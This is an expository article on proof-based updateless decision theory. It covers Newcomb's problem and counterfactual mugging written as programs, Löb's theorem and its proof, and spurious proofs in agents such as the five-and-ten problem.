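# Proof-based and modal updateless decision theory: choosing by what can be proved, and the limits set by Löb's theorem

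## Decision problems as programs, and what a theory can prove about itself

In proof-based updateless decision theory, an agent chooses between actions by looking for formal proofs about their outcomes. The agent is a computer program with a description of its surroundings, which is also a program. It looks for proofs of sentences such as "if I take this action, the outcome is that one", then takes the action with the best provable outcome. Decision theory is the study of what makes one choice better than another, and this version of it uses tools from mathematical logic, chiefly from work on what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong worked out the first versions in the years after 2009, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, developed them further.

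The simplest version of such an agent could not run on any computer, because it has to know whether a proof exists, however long. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). They want to define the best choice first, because without a definition it is hard to say what a practical method should approximate.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record has put two boxes in front of an agent. The small box holds 1,000. The big box holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the agent chooses.

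In the forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the writer cousin_it restated the story as a program. A function A() is the agent, and it returns 1 for "take only the big box" and 2 for "take both". A function U() is the world, and its return value is the agent's payoff. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
def U():
    small = 1000
    if A() == 1:  big = 1000000     # the prediction
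    else:         big = 0
    if A() == 1:  return big        # the choice
    else:         return small + big
```

U() calls A() twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay. A() is deterministic and takes no input, so both calls return the same value. U() returns 1,000,000 if that value is 1 and 1,000 if it is 2. Anyone can verify this from the text of U() alone.

The usual table for Newcomb's problem has four cells, but a deterministic A() can reach only two of them here. It cannot collect 1,001,000 by taking both boxes after the predictor expected one, or 0 by taking one box after the predictor expected two. Causal decision theory, on which an agent should weigh only what its act causes, uses all four cells. Whatever the chance p that the big box is full, it values taking one box at 1,000,000p and taking two at 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it always favors two boxes by 1,000. Soares and Fallenstein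 object to this style of reasoning in a discussion of two identical programs that play a game against each other. They argue that it varies one run of an algorithm while holding another run of the same algorithm fixed, which is logically impossible.

Not every philosopher agrees that this is an error. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as the rational choice in a version where the boxes are transparent, while granting that most people who do so leave with 1,000 and most of the others leave with a million. On that view, how well a type of agent does is no measure of whether its choice was rational. Writing the problem as a program shows that someone who has to write A() and wants U() to be large should make it return 1, though it does not settle the dispute about the word "rational".

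Writing U() with an explicit call to A() makes the problem look somewhat easier than it is, since a real predictor is unlikely to contain a labelled call to A(). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) pointed out that an algorithm's output also has consequences for programs that never call it, if they contain some other subroutine that always returns the same value. In the discussion under the halting-oracle post, cousin_it made a similar point about proofs. If somebody scrambles the code of U() into a provably equivalent program, an agent that searches for proofs can still find out what depends on its output, without being told where its copies are.

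### What if A() returned something else?

The agent in this literature has the source code of both U() and A(), its own program. (A program can contain a full description of itself through a technique called quining.) In one respect, this makes the agent's task harder. A() returns a single value, say 1, and this is a mathematical fact, like 7 being prime. To compare its options, the agent must ask what U() would return if A() returned 2, but A() does not return 2, and a program that did would be a different program.

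Soares and Fallenstein show that two established theories have difficulty here. Evidential decision theory uses the expected payoff conditional on each action. But given an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent, all actions except one have probability zero, and probabilities conditional on them are undefined. Causal decision theory uses a causal graph, removing the arrows that lead into the agent's action and setting the action directly. This requires a graph in which the action is a single node, although it arises from a great many transistors. In Newcomb's problem, the method also changes the second call to A() but not the first.

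Adding a little noise, so that no action has probability zero, rescues the evidential approach only if both calls to A() err together. A commenter under the halting-oracle post proposed something similar. Suppose A() normally returns 2, but each call independently has a small chance ε of returning 1 instead. If the second call returns 1, the first call almost certainly returned 2 and the big box is empty, so taking one box appears to be worth only 1,000,000ε. Taking both appears to be worth 1,000 more, so the agent keeps taking both, as causal decision theory recommends. Another participant replied that it is not very realistic to expect the calls to err together when the copies of an agent are separate players, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

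### The updateless idea

Dai treated the agent as an algorithm that cares about how certain programs run. When it receives an input, it looks for the places where those programs call it with that input, and it picks the output that makes the programs run best by its own preferences. It does not first use the input to rule out worlds in which it would not have received that input. The post did not yet use the name, but this approach became updateless decision theory (UDT), which holds that an agent should choose the output or policy of its algorithm that is best as judged before any observation.

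*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) presents the case that separates this view from its rivals. Omega, an honest being that predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the 100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

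An agent that updates on what it has seen compares −100 with 0 and refuses. Before the toss the sums look different:

- paying on tails: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950
- refusing on tails: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) pays when Omega asks. According to the forum's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse, although they would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

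Dai also wrote the case as a program, with heads and tails swapped and a starting balance of 100. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends with 0 on one side of the coin and 10,100 on the other, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses ends with 100 either way, so the difference is again 4,950. Paying can still be better when the predictor is imperfect. It costs 50 on average and gains 5,000 times the increase in the probability that Omega predicts payment, so paying is better if it raises that probability by more than one percentage point.

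Several readers of Nesov's post thought it was not sensible to pay for a benefit that the agent already knows will not arrive, since the toss is over and the agent has lost. Others answered that anyone who wants to be the kind of agent that pays on tails has to pay when tails comes up. A symmetrical variant makes refusing somewhat harder to defend. Omega asks for 100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays 10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is now certain to gain 9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

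Another objection in the same discussion introduces a second being, No-mega, who gives 10,000 to exactly those agents that would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, refusing is worth 10,000p and paying is worth 4,950(1 − p), so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. The objection seems right, but it seems to count only against the claim that UDT always pays. UDT's recommendation depends on the agent's initial probabilities, which the agent does not later correct by ordinary updating.

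McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formal version, in which the agent selects a whole policy f, a mapping from inputs to outputs. For each f it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the ways the world-programs might run, U(E) is the value of such a run, and M(f, E) is the weight that run receives if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy f* before it looks at any input. When an input X arrives it returns f*(X). Soares and Fallenstein defend this order of operations with a simple comparison: an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, because doing so is itself a policy, and the reverse does not hold.

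This leaves M unexplained. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that forms beliefs about what follows if the algorithm returns one output or another, and he listed the problem as open. Proof-based UDT uses formal proof instead, counting an action as leading to an outcome if a proof exists that it does. What the agent does therefore depends on which sentences about the agent are provable.

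### Peano arithmetic and the box

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, as well as the usual logical symbols. Its axioms include the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier formulas.

Arithmetic can describe agents written as programs because a number can encode any finite sequence of symbols, including the run of a program that stops. The sentence A() = 1 becomes the arithmetical claim that some number encodes a complete run of A() that returns 1. Whenever an ordinary program returns 1, PA proves that it does, because the proof only has to check a finite run step by step.

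Proofs are finite sequences as well. Gödel numbering assigns a code to every formula and every proof, and there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p encodes a correct proof of the formula with code x. The notation □φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a p such that Proof(p, code of φ)", which means that φ has a proof in PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference between PA ⊢ φ and □φ, which are easy to confuse. PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that a proof of φ exists, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic and can occur as a line inside a proof in PA.

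A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. The consistency of PA is the sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The two properties are easy to confuse. The halting-oracle post originally called a theory inconsistent for proving something false about the agent's action, and the word was corrected to "unsound" at a reader's request.

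PA cannot prove every true statement about programs, which is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For example, suppose a program G checks all the proofs in PA one by one and halts if it finds a proof that G never halts. If such a proof existed, G would halt, and PA would also prove that G halts by checking the run, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, no such proof exists, which means that G runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does.

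If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥ (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). We can add this sentence as an axiom and repeat the process. Let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. If PA is sound, so is every theory in this series, because a sound theory is consistent and the added axiom is therefore true. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent but not that PA+1 is, since Gödel's theorem applies to PA+1 as well, and the same holds at every later stage.

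The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. One example is PA with the added false axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If this theory were inconsistent, PA would refute □⊥ and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Take instead a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Is it provable? Nothing obvious speaks for either answer. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is, as a special case of a much more general result:

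**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof needs few facts about □. Löb worked from a list of five conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the three that have since become standard. For all sentences α and β:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ α, then PA ⊢ □α. (PA can check any proof that actually exists.)
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(α → β) → (□α → □β). (Chaining two proofs gives a proof.)
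- **D3.** PA ⊢ □α → □□α. (PA proves the general fact behind D1.)

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property expressible in arithmetic, the lemma gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the statement that its own code has that property. For the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ", the lemma gives a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

Now suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

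1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), an instance of D2.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
8. □ψ → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □ψ → φ, from line 8 and the supposition □φ → φ.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
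12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The supposition enters only at line 9. The first eight lines hold for any φ whatever, true or false.

At his referee's suggestion, Löb added that the same pattern yields a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. But this conditional is B itself, so B is true, and hence A is true, for any A. The reasoning uses no negation. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because □ expresses provability, and the step from "provable" to "true" requires a premise, at line 9, that PA proves only for some φ.

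Henkin's question also has a computational form, which shows why Löb's theorem matters for agents that search for proofs. Let H() be a program that goes through the proofs in PA one by one, returns 1 if it finds a proof that H() = 1, and otherwise runs for ever. This program returns 1, although its only ground for doing so is a proof that it will. From the code, PA proves that if a proof of H() = 1 exists, the search finds it and H() returns 1. This is □φ → φ, where φ is H() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves H() = 1, so the search succeeds.

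Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. If PA proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The proof of Löb's theorem can itself be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This is the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic that captures the general laws of provability.

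### Why PA does not prove that its theorems are true

Mathematicians who use PA generally believe that its theorems are true. For a given sentence φ, PA would express this belief as □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it also proves φ, which makes the implication useless.

One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA proves "If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself, even though the sentence seems unobjectionable. PA+1, a stronger theory, does prove the sentence. If the conjecture were false, there would be a counterexample, which PA could verify by calculation. A PA proof of the conjecture would then make PA inconsistent, which the extra axiom of PA+1 rules out. But PA+1 cannot give the same assurance about its own proofs.

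If a theory contains the principle "if φ has a proof, then φ" for some sentence φ, then it proves φ. The sentence ψ from Löb's proof is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". The theory can use the principle to prove ψ, and once ψ has a proof, φ follows. This argument uses no facts about the subject matter of φ, so a theory that contained the principle for every sentence would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

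Provability differs from knowledge in this respect. Logics of knowledge normally include the axiom that whatever someone knows is true, and for this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the two as stronger and weaker versions of the same notion. An agent that reasons in PA can use a theorem once it has found a proof, but it cannot in general infer a statement from the claim that a proof of it exists.

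### Conditionals with a false antecedent

The agent searches for sentences of the form A() = a → U() = u. In PA, as in classical logic generally, P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, then P → Q is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true.

Suppose that A() returns 1 in Newcomb's problem. Then A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 is true, as it should be, but A() = 2 → U() = 0 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000 are also true. As cousin_it put it, in a deterministic universe it is true that a different choice "would have caused Santa to appear".

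Moving from truth to provability does not help by itself. If A() is an ordinary program that returns 1, PA proves A() = 1 by checking the run, and so proves that A() = 2 is false. Because a falsehood implies anything, PA also proves every conditional that begins with A() = 2. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent whose only instruction is to return "Low", in a world where the options High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that if this agent returns Med, the payoff is 3. A procedure that ranks options by their provable payoffs may therefore recommend Med as the best policy for this agent, although High pays more. Soares and Fallenstein compare the agent to a rock with "Low" written on it and reasonably ask whether it has options at all.

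Conditionals that come from reading U() evidently differ from those that come only from the fact that A() does not return 2, but the difference is hard to state formally. One suggestion in the discussion of the halting-oracle post was to dismiss P → Q as silly when some proof of "not P", or of Q, is shorter than the shortest proof of P → Q. Cousin_it answered that someone could make this criterion fail by tampering with the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. A second suggestion was to trust a conditional if its proof never uses the code of A(), as with the two that come from the text of U(). Its proposer already suspected that this condition was sufficient but not necessary for a conditional to be serious.

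Useless theorems can lead an agent that acts on what it proves to choose badly. Suppose the agent first finds a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0, concludes that the big box is worthless, and returns 2. Then A() = 1 is false, so the conditional is true. A proof like this, which holds only because the agent does not take the action in question, is called a spurious proof. Soundness does not rule it out, because the sentence it proves is true.

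## Choosing by proof search, and bad choices that prove themselves right

A proof-based agent takes the action with the best provable outcome. This rule does not specify the order in which the agent searches for proofs or when it stops, and both affect whether a spurious proof can mislead it.

### The basic procedure

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give a version that starts with the best outcome and works down. (A counterpossible is a conditional about something logically impossible.) For an agent choosing its own action, it looks like this:

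```
def A():
    for u in outcomes, from best to worst:
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                return a
    return the first action on the list
```

No ordinary program can carry out the fourth line, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. The agent therefore uses a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether a statement has a proof of any length.

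In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, each player cooperates (C) or defects (D). Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the copy's action as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defecting.

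The proof-based agent starts with the outcome 3 and looks for a proof of A() = C → U() = 3. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, but showing this takes more than the fact that nobody can exploit an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein warn that if PA could prove A() = D, it could also prove A() = C → U() = 3, because it could refute the antecedent. The agent's own code rules this out. PA proves A() = C → U() = 2 from the text of U(), so a proof of A() = C → U() = 3 would let it refute A() = C. But the agent would return C on finding that proof, so PA would have refuted something true. The same argument excludes a proof of A() = D → U() = 3. The agent then moves on to the outcome 2, finds the proof for C and cooperates, giving no weight to the copy's payoff.

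### Finding copies by proof

The agent never needed to know in this run that its opponent was a copy, or where in U() the copy was, and this is the main attraction of the method. Soares and Fallenstein compare it with a version of UDT that uses a graph with one node for each algorithm and changes the agent's node. Someone would have to draw that graph and recognise the agent's algorithm even if the opponent's version were in another programming language or deliberately scrambled.

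Nesov explored the same point in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) with a variant of Newcomb's problem. U() is the same as before, except that it calls another program, A2(), instead of A() to determine what goes in the big box. A2() always returns the same value as A(), but its code need not look similar. An agent that scans U() for calls to A() finds only the one that determines the payment, concludes that it has no influence over the big box, and takes both boxes. An agent that can prove A2() = A() derives the same two conditionals as before, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and takes one box.

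Nesov recommends that the problem statement not list what depends on the agent. U() is a constant program with no inputs, so its code determines what it returns. The agent usually cannot work out that value in advance, but it can make A() = 1 true by returning 1, and whatever follows from A() = 1 is then also true. Nesov calls a theorem that justifies an action in this way, such as the conjunction of the two conditionals above, a "moral argument".

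A reader of an earlier post by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) suggested a much simpler method than proof search, which replaces every call to A() with a constant, runs U() once for each constant and chooses the constant with the best result. Slepnev conceded that proof search did not add much to this, except when U() contains another program that provably returns the same value as A(). So the gain is limited to problems with hidden copies of A() that PA can prove are copies.

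### Retro-blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein run the procedure on a case they call retro-blackmail. An honest researcher has obtained a wealthy artificial agent's original source code and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can modify itself after the researcher has taken the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

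An agent that was going to refuse would never face the demand. A causal agent nevertheless pays, and it passes up the chance to become an agent that refuses. The researcher's prediction comes from a copy of the old code, and the causal agent regards that copy's behavior as independent of its own. If it is sure that the copy would reject the modification, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified, since $49 million plus $100 million is less than $150 million.

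Soares and Fallenstein leave out the option to self-modify when they apply proof-based UDT, because the agent doesn't need it. The agent chooses between two policies, Pay and Refuse. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0 (no blackmail), −100 (blackmail and payment) and −150 (blackmail and refusal). The agent first looks for a proof that one of the policies leads to 0, the best outcome. It finds no such proof for Pay, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It finds one for Refuse, so it refuses.

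This depends on how U() describes the researcher's behavior. If the researcher released the virus regardless of the prediction, PA would prove that Pay yields −100 and Refuse yields −150, so the same agent would pay.

Being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. The human has heard that the agent predicts people very well, so confidently writes 9. The agent simulates the human, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. The human gets 9 by reasoning about the agent in general terms, without being able to predict it in detail.

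### Three ways to search

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes Slepnev's first published procedure, which used no oracle. The agent examines every proof up to a maximum length, notes each theorem of the form A() = a → U() = u, and returns the a that goes with the largest u. Slepnev claimed credit only for this formalization and attributed the underlying ideas to Nesov, Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

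Most of the theorems this agent collects have false antecedents, since A() returns only one value. The method still works, for a reason Slepnev called very weird. Suppose the agent returns a because A() = a → U() = u has the largest u it found. By returning a, it makes A() = a true. If PA is sound, the conditional is also true, so the payoff is u. In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds the short proof of A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000, so the largest u it finds, and therefore its payoff, is at least 1,000,000.

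A reader pointed out that the argument also implies that the agent finds only one payoff for each action, including those it doesn't take, as long as the limit leaves room for a few extra lines of proof. Suppose the agent found two different payoffs for taking both boxes. PA would then refute A() = 2, and a few more lines would prove that taking both boxes pays a billion. The agent would act on that proof and take both boxes, so PA would have refuted a true statement. The agent's alternatives therefore look to it like consistent possible worlds, although all but one of them are impossible.

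As another reader worked out, the agent cannot repeat this reasoning to prove which action it will take, because the reasoning relies on the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove. PA can prove what the agent returns by checking the whole run of its program, but that proof is too long for the agent to find. If the proof fitted within the limit with a little room to spare, the agent could extend it to a proof that some other action pays a fortune, and would take that action instead.

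The limit is a drawback. Nothing in U() determines what it should be, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls it a "magic constant". If the limit is slightly too low, the agent won't find the proof about the best action.

A program without a limit needs some other reason to stop, since another proof may always turn up later. The obvious rule is to stop at the first proof that recommends an action. Slepnev had studied a program with a similar rule in *AI cooperation in practice*. The program searches proofs up to a fixed length for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev concluded that it returns 1. This is the Henkin program of the previous section with a length limit, and it returns 1 rather than 2 or 3 only because it tries 1 first. If the search began with 2 and the limit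 were high enough, the program would return 2 for the same reason.

An agent with a provability oracle can search without a limit and still finish, because it asks the oracle its questions directly. But if it asks them in a fixed order and stops at the first "yes", the order can matter just as much.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example of a harmful order, the agent can take 5 or 10 and receives what it takes. The agent below has an oracle. It goes through a list of possible payoff pairs, with one payoff for each action, stops at the first pair that PA proves, and takes the action with the higher payoff in that pair.

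```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    else:        return 10

def A():
    for (x, y) in [(5, 0), (5, 10)]:
        if PA proves "A()=5 → U()=x, and A()=10 → U()=y":
            if x > y: return 5
            else:     return 10
```

The second pair on the list is correct, and PA proves it from the text of U() alone. The first looks harmless, since taking 10 does not pay 0. Let φ be the sentence for this first pair: "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", or

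(A() = 5 → U() = 5) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of U().
2. □φ → A() = 5, from the code of A(). The agent checks φ first, and if φ has a proof it returns 5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. A() = 5 → ¬(A() = 10), because A() returns only one value.
4. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0), from line 3, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
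5. A() = 5 → φ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, from lines 2 and 5.
7. φ, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So φ has a proof, the oracle confirms it, and the agent takes 5.

The theorems PA proves here are all true. The agent rejects 10 because PA proves φ, and φ is true only because the agent rejects 10. PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, which together with φ refutes A() = 10, and A() = 10 is indeed false. If we swap the two pairs on the list, the agent reaches the correct pair first and takes 10.

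### Which search orders fail

Line 2 of the derivation requires a proof of φ to exist, and it also requires PA to prove that the agent would act on φ before acting on anything else. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines this second condition for agents that look up each action separately. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

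The derivation now starts from the assumption that A() = 5 is provable. Then A() ≠ 10 is provable, and so is A() = 10 → U() = 0. If the agent checks the payoff 0 first for taking 10, it stores 0 for that action. If it has also stored 5 for taking 5, it takes 5. Hence □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, and Löb's theorem gives A() = 5. Benson-Tilsen marks the two steps that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". These steps cannot hold for every search order, because the same argument would then also prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

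Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends on only two numbers for each action: the payoff the agent asks about first and the payoff the action yields. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent settles ties in favor of taking 10. It then takes 5 exactly when the first payoff it asks about is 0 for taking 10 and either 5 or 10 for taking 5. If it asks about 0 first for both actions, it takes 10, but only because Löb's theorem gives a spurious proof that taking 5 yields 0.

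If the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only order of questions certain to lead to the best action is one in which the agent asks about the highest possible payoff first for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, the agent would store the highest payoff for that action, making it as attractive as possible. Benson-Tilsen compares this with the chicken rule, under which the agent takes an action at once if the theory proves that the agent will not take it.

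The procedure at the start of this section is safe for much the same reason, since it begins with the best outcome. Suppose PA refutes A() = a. Then PA proves that a leads to the best outcome, so the agent returns either a or another action that provably leads there. If PA is sound, the agent cannot return a, so it returns the other action and gets the best outcome. If PA refutes no action, there are no spurious proofs.

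Refuted actions do occur, as retro-blackmail shows. If the agent checks Refuse before Pay, PA can prove from the agent's code that it refuses, and can therefore prove anything about what would happen if it paid. This does no harm, because by then the agent has already found a way to reach the best outcome. The procedure is safe in this way only for agents that apply it to themselves. It still gives wrong recommendations for the agent that always returns "Low", because that agent's code does not depend on what PA proves.

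Slepnev's length-limited agent also avoids the five-and-ten problem if its limit is long enough for the proof that taking 10 yields 10. It may also prove A() = 10 → U() = 0, but this doesn't change its choice, because it picks the action with the largest payoff it has proved. It fails if the limit is long enough for the proof that taking 5 yields 5 but too short for any proof that taking 10 yields 10. It then takes 5 whether or not it has found a spurious proof.

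The vulnerable agents are those that act on the first proof they find. An ordinary program that lists proofs from shortest to longest would probably do well on the problem above, because the correct proof takes only a few lines. The failure happens only if the search reaches a proof of the wrong sentence first, and the search orders in these examples may look contrived.

### Proofs from an unreliable source

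An agent may not control the order in which it finds proofs. Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and Nesov and another forum member asked for a precise example. Slepnev supplied one in March 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

Slepnev's agent does not search for proofs. It receives one from a separate program, Q(), and checks whether it is valid. If it validly proves that some action a leads to a payoff u, and that any other action leads to at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise the agent works out a choice by its own means. In the example, action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. Let X be the sentence

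(A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5) ∧ (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5).

Q() goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, and hands it over. If X has a proof, then Q() finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent receives a valid proof that action 1 is best, and it takes 5 instead of 10. (Q() has to be a separate program because no proof is long enough to contain a full copy of itself.)

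This defeats the design. Checking every step of the proof does not help the agent, because the proof is valid and its conclusion is true. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since such arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post had already described the same difficulty for probabilities. Suppose U() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A malicious adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1, U() will return 1, and that if it takes action 2, U() will return 5, with 99% confidence in both. The agent takes action 2. Both conditionals turn out to be true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so grading advisers by how often their statements are true would not expose this one.

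This can happen even if no one intends harm. Slepnev considered a version of U() that performs a long computation before it returns 10. A straightforward proof about this option has to follow the computation, so it becomes very long. The spurious proof in favor of 5 doesn't need to cover that branch, so it stays about as short as before. A designer might reasonably build a proof searcher that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs, and it could end up with the spurious proof. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same searcher might make the right choice for the wrong reason. This problem seems more serious than the malicious Q(), since real environments often contain branches that take long to compute.

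### Preferring the shortest proof

Spurious proofs appear to be indirect, since they first show that the agent will not take an action and then draw conclusions about what the action would bring. One proposal, mentioned in the previous section, is therefore to dismiss a conditional P → Q if a refutation of P, or a proof of Q, is shorter than any proof of the conditional itself.

Slepnev's objection about tampering is based on how proof length varies between formal systems. Two systems can have the same theorems but different axioms, so a three-line proof in one can take three thousand lines in the other. A malicious choice of axioms can therefore bring the Löbian trap back. To show that an agent behaves correctly, one would have to rely on the exact order in which its proofs appear, and Slepnev saw no way to reason formally about such details. The long computation causes similar trouble for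 an agent that prefers shorter proofs, even if nobody has tampered with its formal system.

These objections concern unusual systems and long computations. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a conditional that has a short proof in ordinary PA and still seems wrong. It is a reply to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, who had proposed a link between short proofs and genuine counterfactual consequences. The agent and its world are these:

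```
def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10": return 1
    return 2

def U():
    if A() == 2:           return 5
    if PA is inconsistent: return 0
    return 10
```

PA has a short proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0, which goes as follows. Suppose A() = 1. Then, by the agent's code, PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10. PA also proves A() = 1, because the proof that made the agent return 1 can be checked in PA. So PA proves U() = 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U() = 0.

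The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Intuitively, action 1 would have given 10, because PA is consistent. The proposed test still accepts the conditional. To refute A() = 1, PA would have to prove that some sentence has no proof, which a consistent PA never does. PA also does not prove U() = 0, which is false. Since neither proof exists, neither can be shorter than the short proof of the conditional. One could reply that the proof is right and the intuition wrong. The test alone does not settle this dispute, which returns with the Troll Bridge problem.

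### A small chance of random action

The other proposal, also from the discussion of the halting-oracle post, gives every action some positive probability, so that no proof can rule it out. The commenter who suggested this meant the randomness to exist only in an imaginary version of the world that the agent reasons about, in which each agent has a small probability p of being replaced by one that picks actions at random.

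This works in the five-and-ten problem. The imaginary agent takes 10 with probability at least p/2, and whenever it does, it receives 10. A proof that the real agent takes 5 doesn't change this conditional payoff, so the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes 10.

Adding random errors fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, as it does in Newcomb's problem, if the errors are independent. Suppose both players normally cooperate and each does the opposite with a small probability ε. A player's expected payoff is 2(1 − ε) + 0ε = 2 − 2ε given that it cooperates and 3(1 − ε) + 1ε = 3 − 2ε given that it defects, so defecting looks better by 1. The difference is the same if both normally defect, so the agent defects against its copy. If the two always err together, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

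To get the second result, the designer has to specify that the copies share their errors, which requires knowing where the copies are. Proof search was attractive because it made this unnecessary. The commenter hoped to identify the agents in a world as the things that are not immediately predictable, and thought this could be made rigorous. Slepnev wanted an exact definition, arguing that the aim at this stage was to say what optimization means before building anything that optimizes well.

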